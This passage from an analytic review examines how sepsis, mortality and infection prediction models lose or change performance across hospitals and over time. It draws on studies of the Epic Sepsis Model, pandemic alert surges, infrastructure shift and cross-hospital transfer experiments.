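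Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect at Michigan in 77,582 hospitalisations between October 2018 and December 2020, a period that includes the alert surge of April 2020. For each hospitalisation, they took the highest score before each of three cut-off times.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
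|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. The model, hospital and patients were the same throughout, yet the AUROC ranged from good to no better than chance. Early scores are also based on less data, which would weaken any model. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model that used no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of data therefore probably explains much of the fall in Epic's model, and reliance on clinicians' orders probably explains the rest.

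The model's reliance on doctors' suspicion could also make its performance differ between hospitals. At Michigan, an order came before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases. At a hospital where doctors wait longer to act, the same model would have less evidence of their suspicion to use and would appear to perform worse, even if the patients were identical. This would be institutional shift caused by clinical practice. A study of one hospital cannot measure how much of the variation in performance between hospitals this shift explains.

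### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Epic changed the outcome the model is trained to predict and allowed hospitals to fine-tune the model on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

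Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large specialist referral hospital. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals. MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. Each system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers used the same definition of sepsis at every site and ignored scores from after a patient met it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of cases.

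| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
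| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Michigan had a lower PPV than MetroHealth, although its sepsis rate was nearly three times as high, because the model gave false alerts for a much larger share of Michigan's patients without sepsis. A prevalence shift alone would have given Michigan the higher PPV.

A single national threshold would perform differently across the sites in the table. Epic recommends a score of 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. It would catch more than 60% at the other three sites, but with more false alerts than the table shows. Lowering the threshold to 14 everywhere would bring Michigan up to 60% but add still more false alerts at the other sites. Some of the spread in scores may come from the fine-tuning, since each site in effect ran its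 own version of the model and the same score may not correspond to the same risk at each.

Even within one organisation, a single threshold is a compromise between patient groups. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

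Laboratory speed can also affect the model's sensitivity. Version 2 gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed cases would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Hospitals with similar patients could differ in this way only because one takes longer to draw and process blood.

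Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROCs fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they excluded scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate order. Much of the model's measured accuracy may therefore still come from scores produced after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis.

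### Why AUROC was highest where sepsis was rarest

Prevalence does not itself change the AUROC, but a hospital can have a low sepsis rate because many of its patients are barely ill. A model easily ranks these patients below those with sepsis, which raises the AUROC.

In an invented example, a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis, and the model's AUROC among them is 0.75. The hospital then adds to the analysis 2,000 people who visited its emergency department with minor complaints and went home. None has sepsis, and all score lower than every patient who does. The sepsis rate falls from 7% to 2.3%. Averaged over all pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the AUROC becomes

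(930 × 0.75 + 2,000 × 1) / 2,930 = 0.92

The model is no better at finding sepsis among the admitted patients than it was before.

Something similar probably happened in the four health systems. The median stay was about five hours at MetroHealth and 30 hours in Oregon, which suggests that many of MetroHealth's patients came to the emergency department and went home. The effect is directly visible at Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 for all 198,494 encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

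Wong and colleagues add that sepsis that begins outside hospital may be easier to detect than sepsis that develops during a stay. A patient with an infection stands out in an emergency department, whereas a patient recovering from major surgery may already have a fever and a fast heart rate. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours of a score was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The AUROC varied much less by type of hospital. Over whole encounters, it was 0.88 in the academic hospitals and 0.90 in the community hospitals.

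Another sepsis model's performance declined similarly across departments of a single hospital. Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, tested their own model, BIAlert, in a Spanish hospital. Its AUROC was 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on medical wards and 0.857 in critical care, though the last figure is imprecise. Of 61 clinical measurements, 58 differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis in the emergency department, but only 23 did in intensive care. A difference can also be non-significant because there are few patients, so this drop may exaggerate the clinical difference between the departments. Borges-Sa and colleagues suggest that some markers lose their value where most patients already have inflammation.

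AUROC varied slightly more between services in that one hospital (a spread of 0.12) than between the four American health systems (0.10). A referral centre can therefore report a lower AUROC than a community hospital even if the model works equally well for each kind of patient in both. Such a difference in case mix is one form of institutional shift, but a hospital-wide average does not show which services it comes from. To judge whether the alert will help on its cancer ward, a hospital needs results from cancer wards elsewhere.

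### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to the records. The choice of rules may explain much of the original disagreement over version 1. One of the researchers behind the 2021 validation said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise, and the two also differed on when sepsis began. Epic's AUROC of 0.76–0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 therefore came from different hospitals and used different definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite another hospital's evaluation of version 1 that relied on diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

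Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the sepsis definition by comparing the same set of scores with three common definitions. They had trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters from their health system, using the first definition in the table.

| Definition | Main use | Main criteria | Share of encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | suspected infection and organ dysfunction | 2.9% | 0.89 |
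| SEP-1 | quality reporting by US hospitals | signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The hospitals, patients and scores were the same in every row, but the AUROC varied by 0.09, almost as much as it did between Wong and colleagues' four health systems. If one hospital reported results for SEP-1 and another for the Adult Sepsis Event, a reader could easily mistake the difference for institutional shift. The model did best on SEP-1 even though it was trained to predict Sepsis-3. This may be because SEP-1 relies heavily on abnormal vital signs and blood results, which are also inputs to the model.

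Hospitals that share a definition of sepsis can still count cases differently. The version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used counts an infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. A hospital where doctors order cultures readily will record more sepsis, and probably milder sepsis, than one where they order few. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated do not count as cases.

### Scoring by patient or by prediction

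A patient who stays for a day receives nearly a hundred scores, and researchers must decide how to combine them. In Tuttle and colleagues' study of three Boston-area hospitals, evaluating the scores hour by hour instead of using one score per stay lowered the AUROC by 0.24, more than twice the spread in AUROC between the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by patient makes the model look more accurate than it is. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any false alarm earlier in the stay. For a patient without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay. But half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while the median stay with sepsis was nearly seven days.

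This could also favour hospitals with short stays. In Wong and colleagues' study, the median patient received 11 scores at MetroHealth and 93 at Michigan, so patients at Michigan had many more chances to exceed the threshold by accident. When they instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC was 0.86 at MetroHealth and 0.75 at Michigan. The gap was as large as before, so the number of scores per patient is unlikely to be its main cause.

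Hospitals can also change the model's measured performance by muting repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Two hospitals with the same model and similar patients could therefore get different results if their muting rules differ.

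### How much of the variation is institutional shift

The best evidence of a real difference between hospitals comes from version 1. Wong and colleagues ran it silently beside version 2 in the same four health systems, with the same patients, definition and scoring rules. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its coefficients are fixed, so local fine-tuning can't explain that spread, and neither can a difference in method. The hospitals' patients, practices or records must have differed in ways that affected the model's performance.

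The AUROC range of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 is better known but is weaker evidence of institutional shift, because each site had already reduced the mismatch with the development data by fine-tuning the model on its own patients. Much of the remaining variation probably reflects how hard each site's patients are to rank by risk. Michigan's AUROC may therefore have fallen far yet be close to the best achievable there with the same inputs, in which case more retraining on those inputs would not raise it. Testing this would require comparing version 2 at each site with the best model that could be built from local data, which Wong and colleagues did not do.

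Their study also doesn't show how much fine-tuning helped. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, but Epic had also changed the algorithm and the target outcome, and no site ran version 2 without fine-tuning. Tuttle and colleagues ran the untuned model, and its PPV was 14.5% at a sensitivity of 62%. At Mass General Brigham, which is in the same region and had a similar sepsis rate, the locally trained model had a PPV of 20% at a sensitivity of 60%. This difference is consistent with a benefit from local training, but the patients were different, and Tuttle and colleagues used a simpler measure of organ dysfunction and a different scoring window.

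Four health systems are also too few to separate the possible causes. The two that contributed only referral hospitals had more sepsis, later onset and longer stays, any of which could explain their lower AUROCs. The live alerts may also have affected the results, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, but version 1 was already triggering alerts at all four sites, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect that both versions share.

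The periods of observation differed too, from two months at Emory to 17 months in Oregon, each starting when the site switched to version 2. Wong and colleagues reported one set of results for each hospital's whole period, so their table cannot show whether the model's performance at a hospital declined steadily or remained stable over those months.

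## Deployed models followed over time in the same hospital

In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within a month, while the hospitals' prediction models stayed the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model generated in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

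| Start of week, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share rose at most of the larger hospitals and varied more among the smaller ones. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses had reported that there were too many.

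The surge appears to have had two stages, based on the weekly figures. In the first two weeks, the hospitals had 2,969 fewer patients and only 121 more alerts a day. In the next two weeks, the number of patients fell by 386, but daily alerts rose by 436. The drop in patients alone could have raised the share from 9% to at most 14%, even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. The rest of the rise, to 23%, must have come from more alerts among the patients in the hospitals.

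### Two explanations of the surge

Finlayson and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Michigan's alerts as spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, fever in a hospital patient was often a sign of a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of the new virus. This would be concept shift, because the same inputs would carry a lower risk of the outcome. Their account deserves attention because one of them chaired the committee that switched the model off. However, they give no figures for the model's accuracy, and they also attribute the alerts to a change in patients' demographics, which would be covariate shift.

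In the alert study, Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to the cancellation of elective surgery and more severe illness among the remaining patients. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. If sicker patients fully explained the increase, the relationship between the model's inputs and sepsis could have stayed the same, and the extra alerts could have been as accurate as the earlier ones.

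The PPV would fall if fever had become a weaker sign of sepsis, but it could hold steady or rise if the patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan is an author of both the letter and the alert study. The alert study, published four months after the letter, says only that dataset shift could have caused the increase.

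Even a measured PPV would depend on what counts as sepsis. Severe COVID-19 can damage organs through the body's response to infection, which fits the general definition. An alert for such a patient could be correct but of little use because, as Wong and colleagues point out, many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. The surge is strong evidence that operational shift can overload staff within weeks, which alone may be a good reason to pause an alert, but it is much weaker evidence that the model's predictions became less accurate.

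### Models whose accuracy researchers measured

A cancer model at the University of Pennsylvania raised too few alerts during the pandemic. Since January 2019, clinicians there have used it to estimate the risk that an outpatient with cancer will die within 180 days. A risk above 10% prompts them to discuss the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020.

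| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments flagged as high risk | 35% | 28% |
| Mean predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Sensitivity | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Appointments by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Appointments with no preceding laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |

Patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate were similar in the two periods, so the model was missing more of the patients who went on to die. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the main reason was that patients used care differently. They stayed at home and had fewer blood tests, and in the later period the model gave an average risk of 1.5% to patients without recent tests and 14.0% to the others. This is an example of informative missingness, because before the pandemic a patient without tests was usually one whose doctor saw no need for them. In 2020, a patient without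 tests could also be sick and avoiding the hospital.

By a rough calculation, the increase in missing tests accounts for only a little over a third of the 2.2-point fall in mean predicted risk. If the share of appointments without tests had stayed at 17.7%, and the average risk in each group had been as observed, the mean in the later period would have been about 11.8% instead of 11.0%. Telemedicine patients also had slightly lower scores than patients seen in person (10.3% versus 11.2%). Parikh and colleagues could not rule out unmeasured changes, such as in how advanced the cancers were.

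*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that neither calibration nor overall discrimination declined markedly. This is compatible with a large loss of sensitivity, because a small drop in all scores moves patients who were just above the 10% threshold below it without changing their ranking. A hospital that checked only the AUROC might have missed this loss. By the end of 2020 the scores had begun to return to normal, presumably because patients had resumed routine care.

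#### A rarer outcome among American veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate the risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million people. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original coefficients to patients' data from each December between 2016 and 2020 and checked the outcomes the following March. Over this period, the PPV among the tenth of patients with the highest scores fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponds to about 18,300 more false positives. The AUROC remained stable, but the predicted risks became inaccurate for the patients at highest risk.

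Most of this fall follows from the outcome becoming rarer. Because the threshold always flags 10% of patients, the PPV depends on only two other numbers:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / 10%

This gives 48.4% × 3.76% / 10% = 18.2% for the 2016 scores and 47.8% × 2.97% / 10% = 14.2% for the 2020 scores. The model still identified nearly the same share of the patients who were later admitted or died, but such patients were less common. Kolla and colleagues also identified 19 inputs whose distribution had changed, including clinic visits, telehealth use and laboratory results. Refitting the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift, which would be expected if prevalence was the main cause.

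They link the most pronounced changes to the pandemic, but the timing only partly supports this. About two-thirds of the fall in PPV, from 18.4% to 15.7%, occurred between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The outcome period for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic affected only its last weeks. Something else, such as an earlier decline in admissions or a change in how the health system recorded them, probably contributed.

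The change also affected a measure of the quality of care, the share of the health system's high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit. This share hardly moved, from 2.9% for 2018 to 2.8% for 2020, but the group of patients behind it changed. Among the high-risk patients who had a visit, the proportion who were neither admitted nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

### The same three models in two hospitals

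Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested whether a pandemic affects different hospitals' models in the same way, which would make one hospital's experience a good guide for others. They studied models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a general community hospital and one specialising in heart disease and diabetes. Most of the researchers worked for the health software company Dedalus. They trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital on older records, then applied the models to later records, up to 2021, to imitate deployment. Staff did not use these predictions, so the models could not have changed the data by affecting care.

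None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC from year to year. However, the number of alerts changed at the community hospital, including alerts for sepsis.

| Sepsis model | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community hospital: AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Community hospital: patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Community hospital: patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
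| Specialist hospital: AUROC | – | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Specialist hospital: patients with an alert | – | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| Specialist hospital: patients with sepsis | – | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose by about 45% in three years, although sepsis was no more common in 2021 than in 2018. Even if the model had flagged every patient with sepsis, its PPV would have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The increase in alerts was similar in size to that in the 24 American hospitals, but it took years instead of weeks and began before the pandemic. Alerts for delirium and kidney injury also rose at the community hospital. At the specialist hospital, the alert rates of all three models stayed roughly constant through the pandemic.

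Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that longer records caused the increase. Staff at the community hospital entered more observations per patient each year, which gave the model more chances to detect signs of risk. But records also grew longer at the specialist hospital, where alerts did not increase, so record length cannot fully explain the increase. The effect of a change over time seems to depend on the institution, which limits what a hospital can learn from a report of drift elsewhere.

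The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted at the community hospital, and that of the sepsis model shifted slightly at the specialist one. The kidney injury models stayed well calibrated at both. To check whether this was only because kidney injury was more common and supplied more data, the researchers reduced the number of patients and the rate of kidney injury in their data, but no shift appeared. They suspect the difference comes from how hospitals record the outcomes. The researchers identified sepsis and delirium from billing codes, which change with coding policy, but identified kidney injury using a fixed rule based on laboratory values. At the specialist hospital, for example, recorded delirium had become more common after efforts to recognise it better, so the researchers discarded the hospital's data from before 2017.

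The researchers concluded that the shifts had no effect on the models' clinical usefulness because decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alerts against false ones at different thresholds, showed no significant difference between years. But they lacked reliable times of onset, so they evaluated each prediction at the end of the hospital stay, when the record contained the most information. The results therefore do not show whether the alerts would have remained useful earlier in the stay, when clinicians could still act on them.

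### Gradual decline in four unchanged systems

Unlike a sudden event, a slow decline in performance may give staff no reason to look for problems. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four prediction systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months of routine use. He chose systems whose parameters, inputs, thresholds and purpose stayed the same throughout, so any change in performance had to come from outside the model. The table gives each measure at validation, in the first six months of use, and later.

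| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

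In System A, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, but the calibration slope dropped from 1.01 to 0.88. Later the slope reached 0.71 and the intercept −0.36. That intercept means the actual odds of a transfer were on average about 30% lower than predicted, and the slope means the model exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. The model still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but a fixed threshold would now flag many patients whose true risk was below it.

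Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than discrimination. This describes Systems A and B well, but System D only partly. System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest loss of the four systems, while its calibration slope declined less than that of A or B.

#### Missing and late data

To look for causes, Kopanitsa tested whether the calibration slope was lower in months when certain features of the data had changed. The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0 means no association, and a negative coefficient means the slope was lower when the indicator was higher.

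| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing inputs were clearly associated with worse calibration in all four systems, and late data were in all but System C. The coefficients for demographics were close to zero and statistically compatible with no association. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not yet completed. The patients could therefore have stayed much the same while the model received less and less information about them.

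A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, but it can measure calibration only after the true outcomes are recorded. This label delay was one to three days for System A, 3 to 14 days for System B and two to eight weeks for System C. In Kopanitsa's data, missing and late inputs increased before calibration worsened or at the same time.

The study is limited to four systems in one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised them, so other researchers cannot check what happened to a particular product. He also gives no calendar dates, so readers cannot tell whether the pandemic played a part. The associations do not establish causes. Each system provided only 18 to 24 months of data, and two quantities that both change steadily over such a period will be correlated even if neither affects the other. However, Kopanitsa did allow for a general time trend in a pooled analysis of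 the systems, and the associations with missing and late data remained when he left out any one system.

The models may also have changed the outcomes. Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act during a hospital stay, came to overestimate risk more than C and D did, as would be expected if staff had prevented some of the predicted outcomes. Kopanitsa acknowledged this possibility but did not model it.

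He measured the fall in AUROC from its validation value but did not train new models for comparison, so the study cannot show whether retraining would have restored it. Recalibration, however, could have corrected much of the error in the predicted risks.

### How much of a fall is due to time

Between a validation study and live use, time passes and the route by which data reach the model changes, so a comparison of the two mixes both changes. Developers usually work with a research database that staff have had days or years to complete and correct, while a live model has to use whatever is in the record when it makes a prediction. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between a model's development and live data pipelines *infrastructure shift*. It can appear on the first day of use, in the same hospital that supplied the development data.

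They measured it at the University of Michigan with a model that predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. The model is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on admissions from 2013 to 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021 it ran silently on live data. The researchers later extracted the same patients' data from the research database, which gave them three datasets to compare.

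| Period | Source of data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | live pipeline | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so a lower score is better. The first two rows differ only in time, and the last two only in the source of the data. The total loss of performance is the sum of the two differences:

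total loss = loss due to time + loss due to infrastructure

AUROC: 0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

Brier score: 0.026 = 0.023 + 0.003

The live pipeline accounted for the whole loss in AUROC, which otherwise improved slightly in the later year, but the passage of time accounted for nearly 90% of the worsening in the Brier score. Ötles and colleagues attribute the loss primarily to infrastructure shift in their abstract, but explain in the body of the paper that this is true only of the AUROC.

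The AUROC result is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes zero, so there may have been no loss to divide between the two causes. The part due to infrastructure was not statistically significant either. Only 188 of the 26,864 patients in the later year had the infection, too few to measure such a small difference. For the Brier score, the interval runs from 0.016 to 0.110, so that loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

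But the Brier scores are high for such a rare infection. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.007. The scores of 0.163 to 0.189 are more than 20 times higher, so the model greatly overestimated most patients' risk in both years, partly because the researchers used each patient's highest daily prediction. There were so few infected patients that they could add at most 0.007 to the Brier score, so most of the increase from 0.163 to 0.186 must have come from higher predicted risks for patients who never had the infection. The result is evidence that the predicted risks changed in level over time, which recalibration might correct, but it is little evidence of whether the model had become worse at finding infections.

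#### What differed between the pipelines

The live pipeline did receive different data. For the same patients on the same days, 77% of the inputs differed between the two sources at least once, and 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. Most of these differences had little effect on the risk scores, and the scores from the two sources had a correlation of 0.9. Only 46 patients had scores that differed by more than 0.5, and for 41 of them the live pipeline had failed to run on many days of their stay.

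To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers took the live data from the first half of the study and replaced one group of inputs at a time with the corrected version from the research database. Replacing patients' past medications produced the largest improvement, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing current medications raised it by 0.005, and replacing locations within the hospital raised it by 0.003. Replacing the vital signs lowered it by 0.003.

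Ötles and colleagues trace the differences to two problems. The first was errors in the pipeline. For example, the live system and the research database translated the same location codes differently, which programmers can fix by using the same software for both. The second was that records change after staff first enter them. Doctors cancel or revise medication orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. Developers cannot make this information arrive sooner, but they can choose inputs that change less. The Michigan team replaced medication orders with records of the doses patients had received, which come later but are more reliable.

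During the pandemic, this model's AUROC on comparable data was no worse than a year earlier, even though Michigan opened new units for COVID-19 patients and the mix of admissions and locations changed. The researchers hypothesize that stricter hygiene prevented some infections from spreading within the hospital, so more of the remaining cases were in patients who already carried the bacterium, whom the model can identify more easily.

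Few studies of live models have the third dataset needed for this separation. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, for instance, describes a model that predicts death after surgery, whose AUROC was significantly but modestly lower in live use than in development. The original data covered both inpatients and outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients, so a change in case mix could have lowered the AUROC even if the model and the pipeline worked as intended. To find the cause of such a drop, a hospital can extract the same patients' data for the live period again, this time from its research database. If the model performs well on those data, the hospital should repair the pipeline before considering retraining.

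## Experiments that train in one hospital and test in another

Studies of live models can rarely explain why two hospitals get different results, because each hospital has its own patients, alert settings and way of counting cases. A transfer experiment removes some of these differences. Researchers train a model on stored records from some hospitals and test it on records from others. They can keep the outcome definition, inputs, algorithm and number of training patients the same, and they can swap the training and test hospitals to see whether a model transfers equally well in both directions. They can also train a second model at the test hospital, to measure how the first model compares with a local one as well as how much its performance fell between hospitals. Clinicians never see the predictions, so the model cannot change the outcomes used to test it.

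### The first failures

*A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) used Bayes' theorem to choose among 33 diagnoses for patients with suspected congenital heart disease. The calculation required the frequency of each diagnosis and how often each of 50 findings, such as a particular heart murmur, occurred with it. Warner and colleagues expected disease frequency and patient age to vary between populations, but thought the other figures "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". Apart from age, this assumes that hospitals differ only by a prevalence shift. In 36 patients, the model's most probable diagnosis was correct at least as often as the diagnoses of three experienced cardiologists.

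After the model failed on patients from elsewhere, Bruce and Yarnall followed up with data from three sites and found similar failures. According to Lasko and colleagues, Bruce and Yarnall attributed the failures to differences in the conditional probabilities, including those Warner had expected to stay constant. If they were right, correcting for prevalence alone could not have fixed the model.

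In *The haze of Bayes, the aerial palaces of decision analysis* (1977), the physician Alvan Feinstein went further and rejected the whole approach, complaining that clinicians had become "infatuated" with mathematical models. Lasko and colleagues summarise his objection as the claim that the accuracy, frequency and even definitions of clinical observations differ from site to site. Tim de Dombal's later doubts carry weight because his own program had worked so well in Leeds. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported an accuracy of 91.8% in 304 patients there.

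### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Modern models can use far more of the data than Warner's could, including traces of where it came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They tested the networks on new images from those two sites and on 3,807 images from Indiana University's network. The table gives the AUROCs.

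| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Which move did more harm depends on whether harm is measured by the fall or the gap. The Mount Sinai model had the larger fall, losing 0.085 when it moved to the NIH, compared with 0.055 for the NIH model when it moved to Mount Sinai. The NIH model had the larger gap, scoring 0.107 below Mount Sinai's own model, compared with 0.033 for the Mount Sinai model at the NIH.

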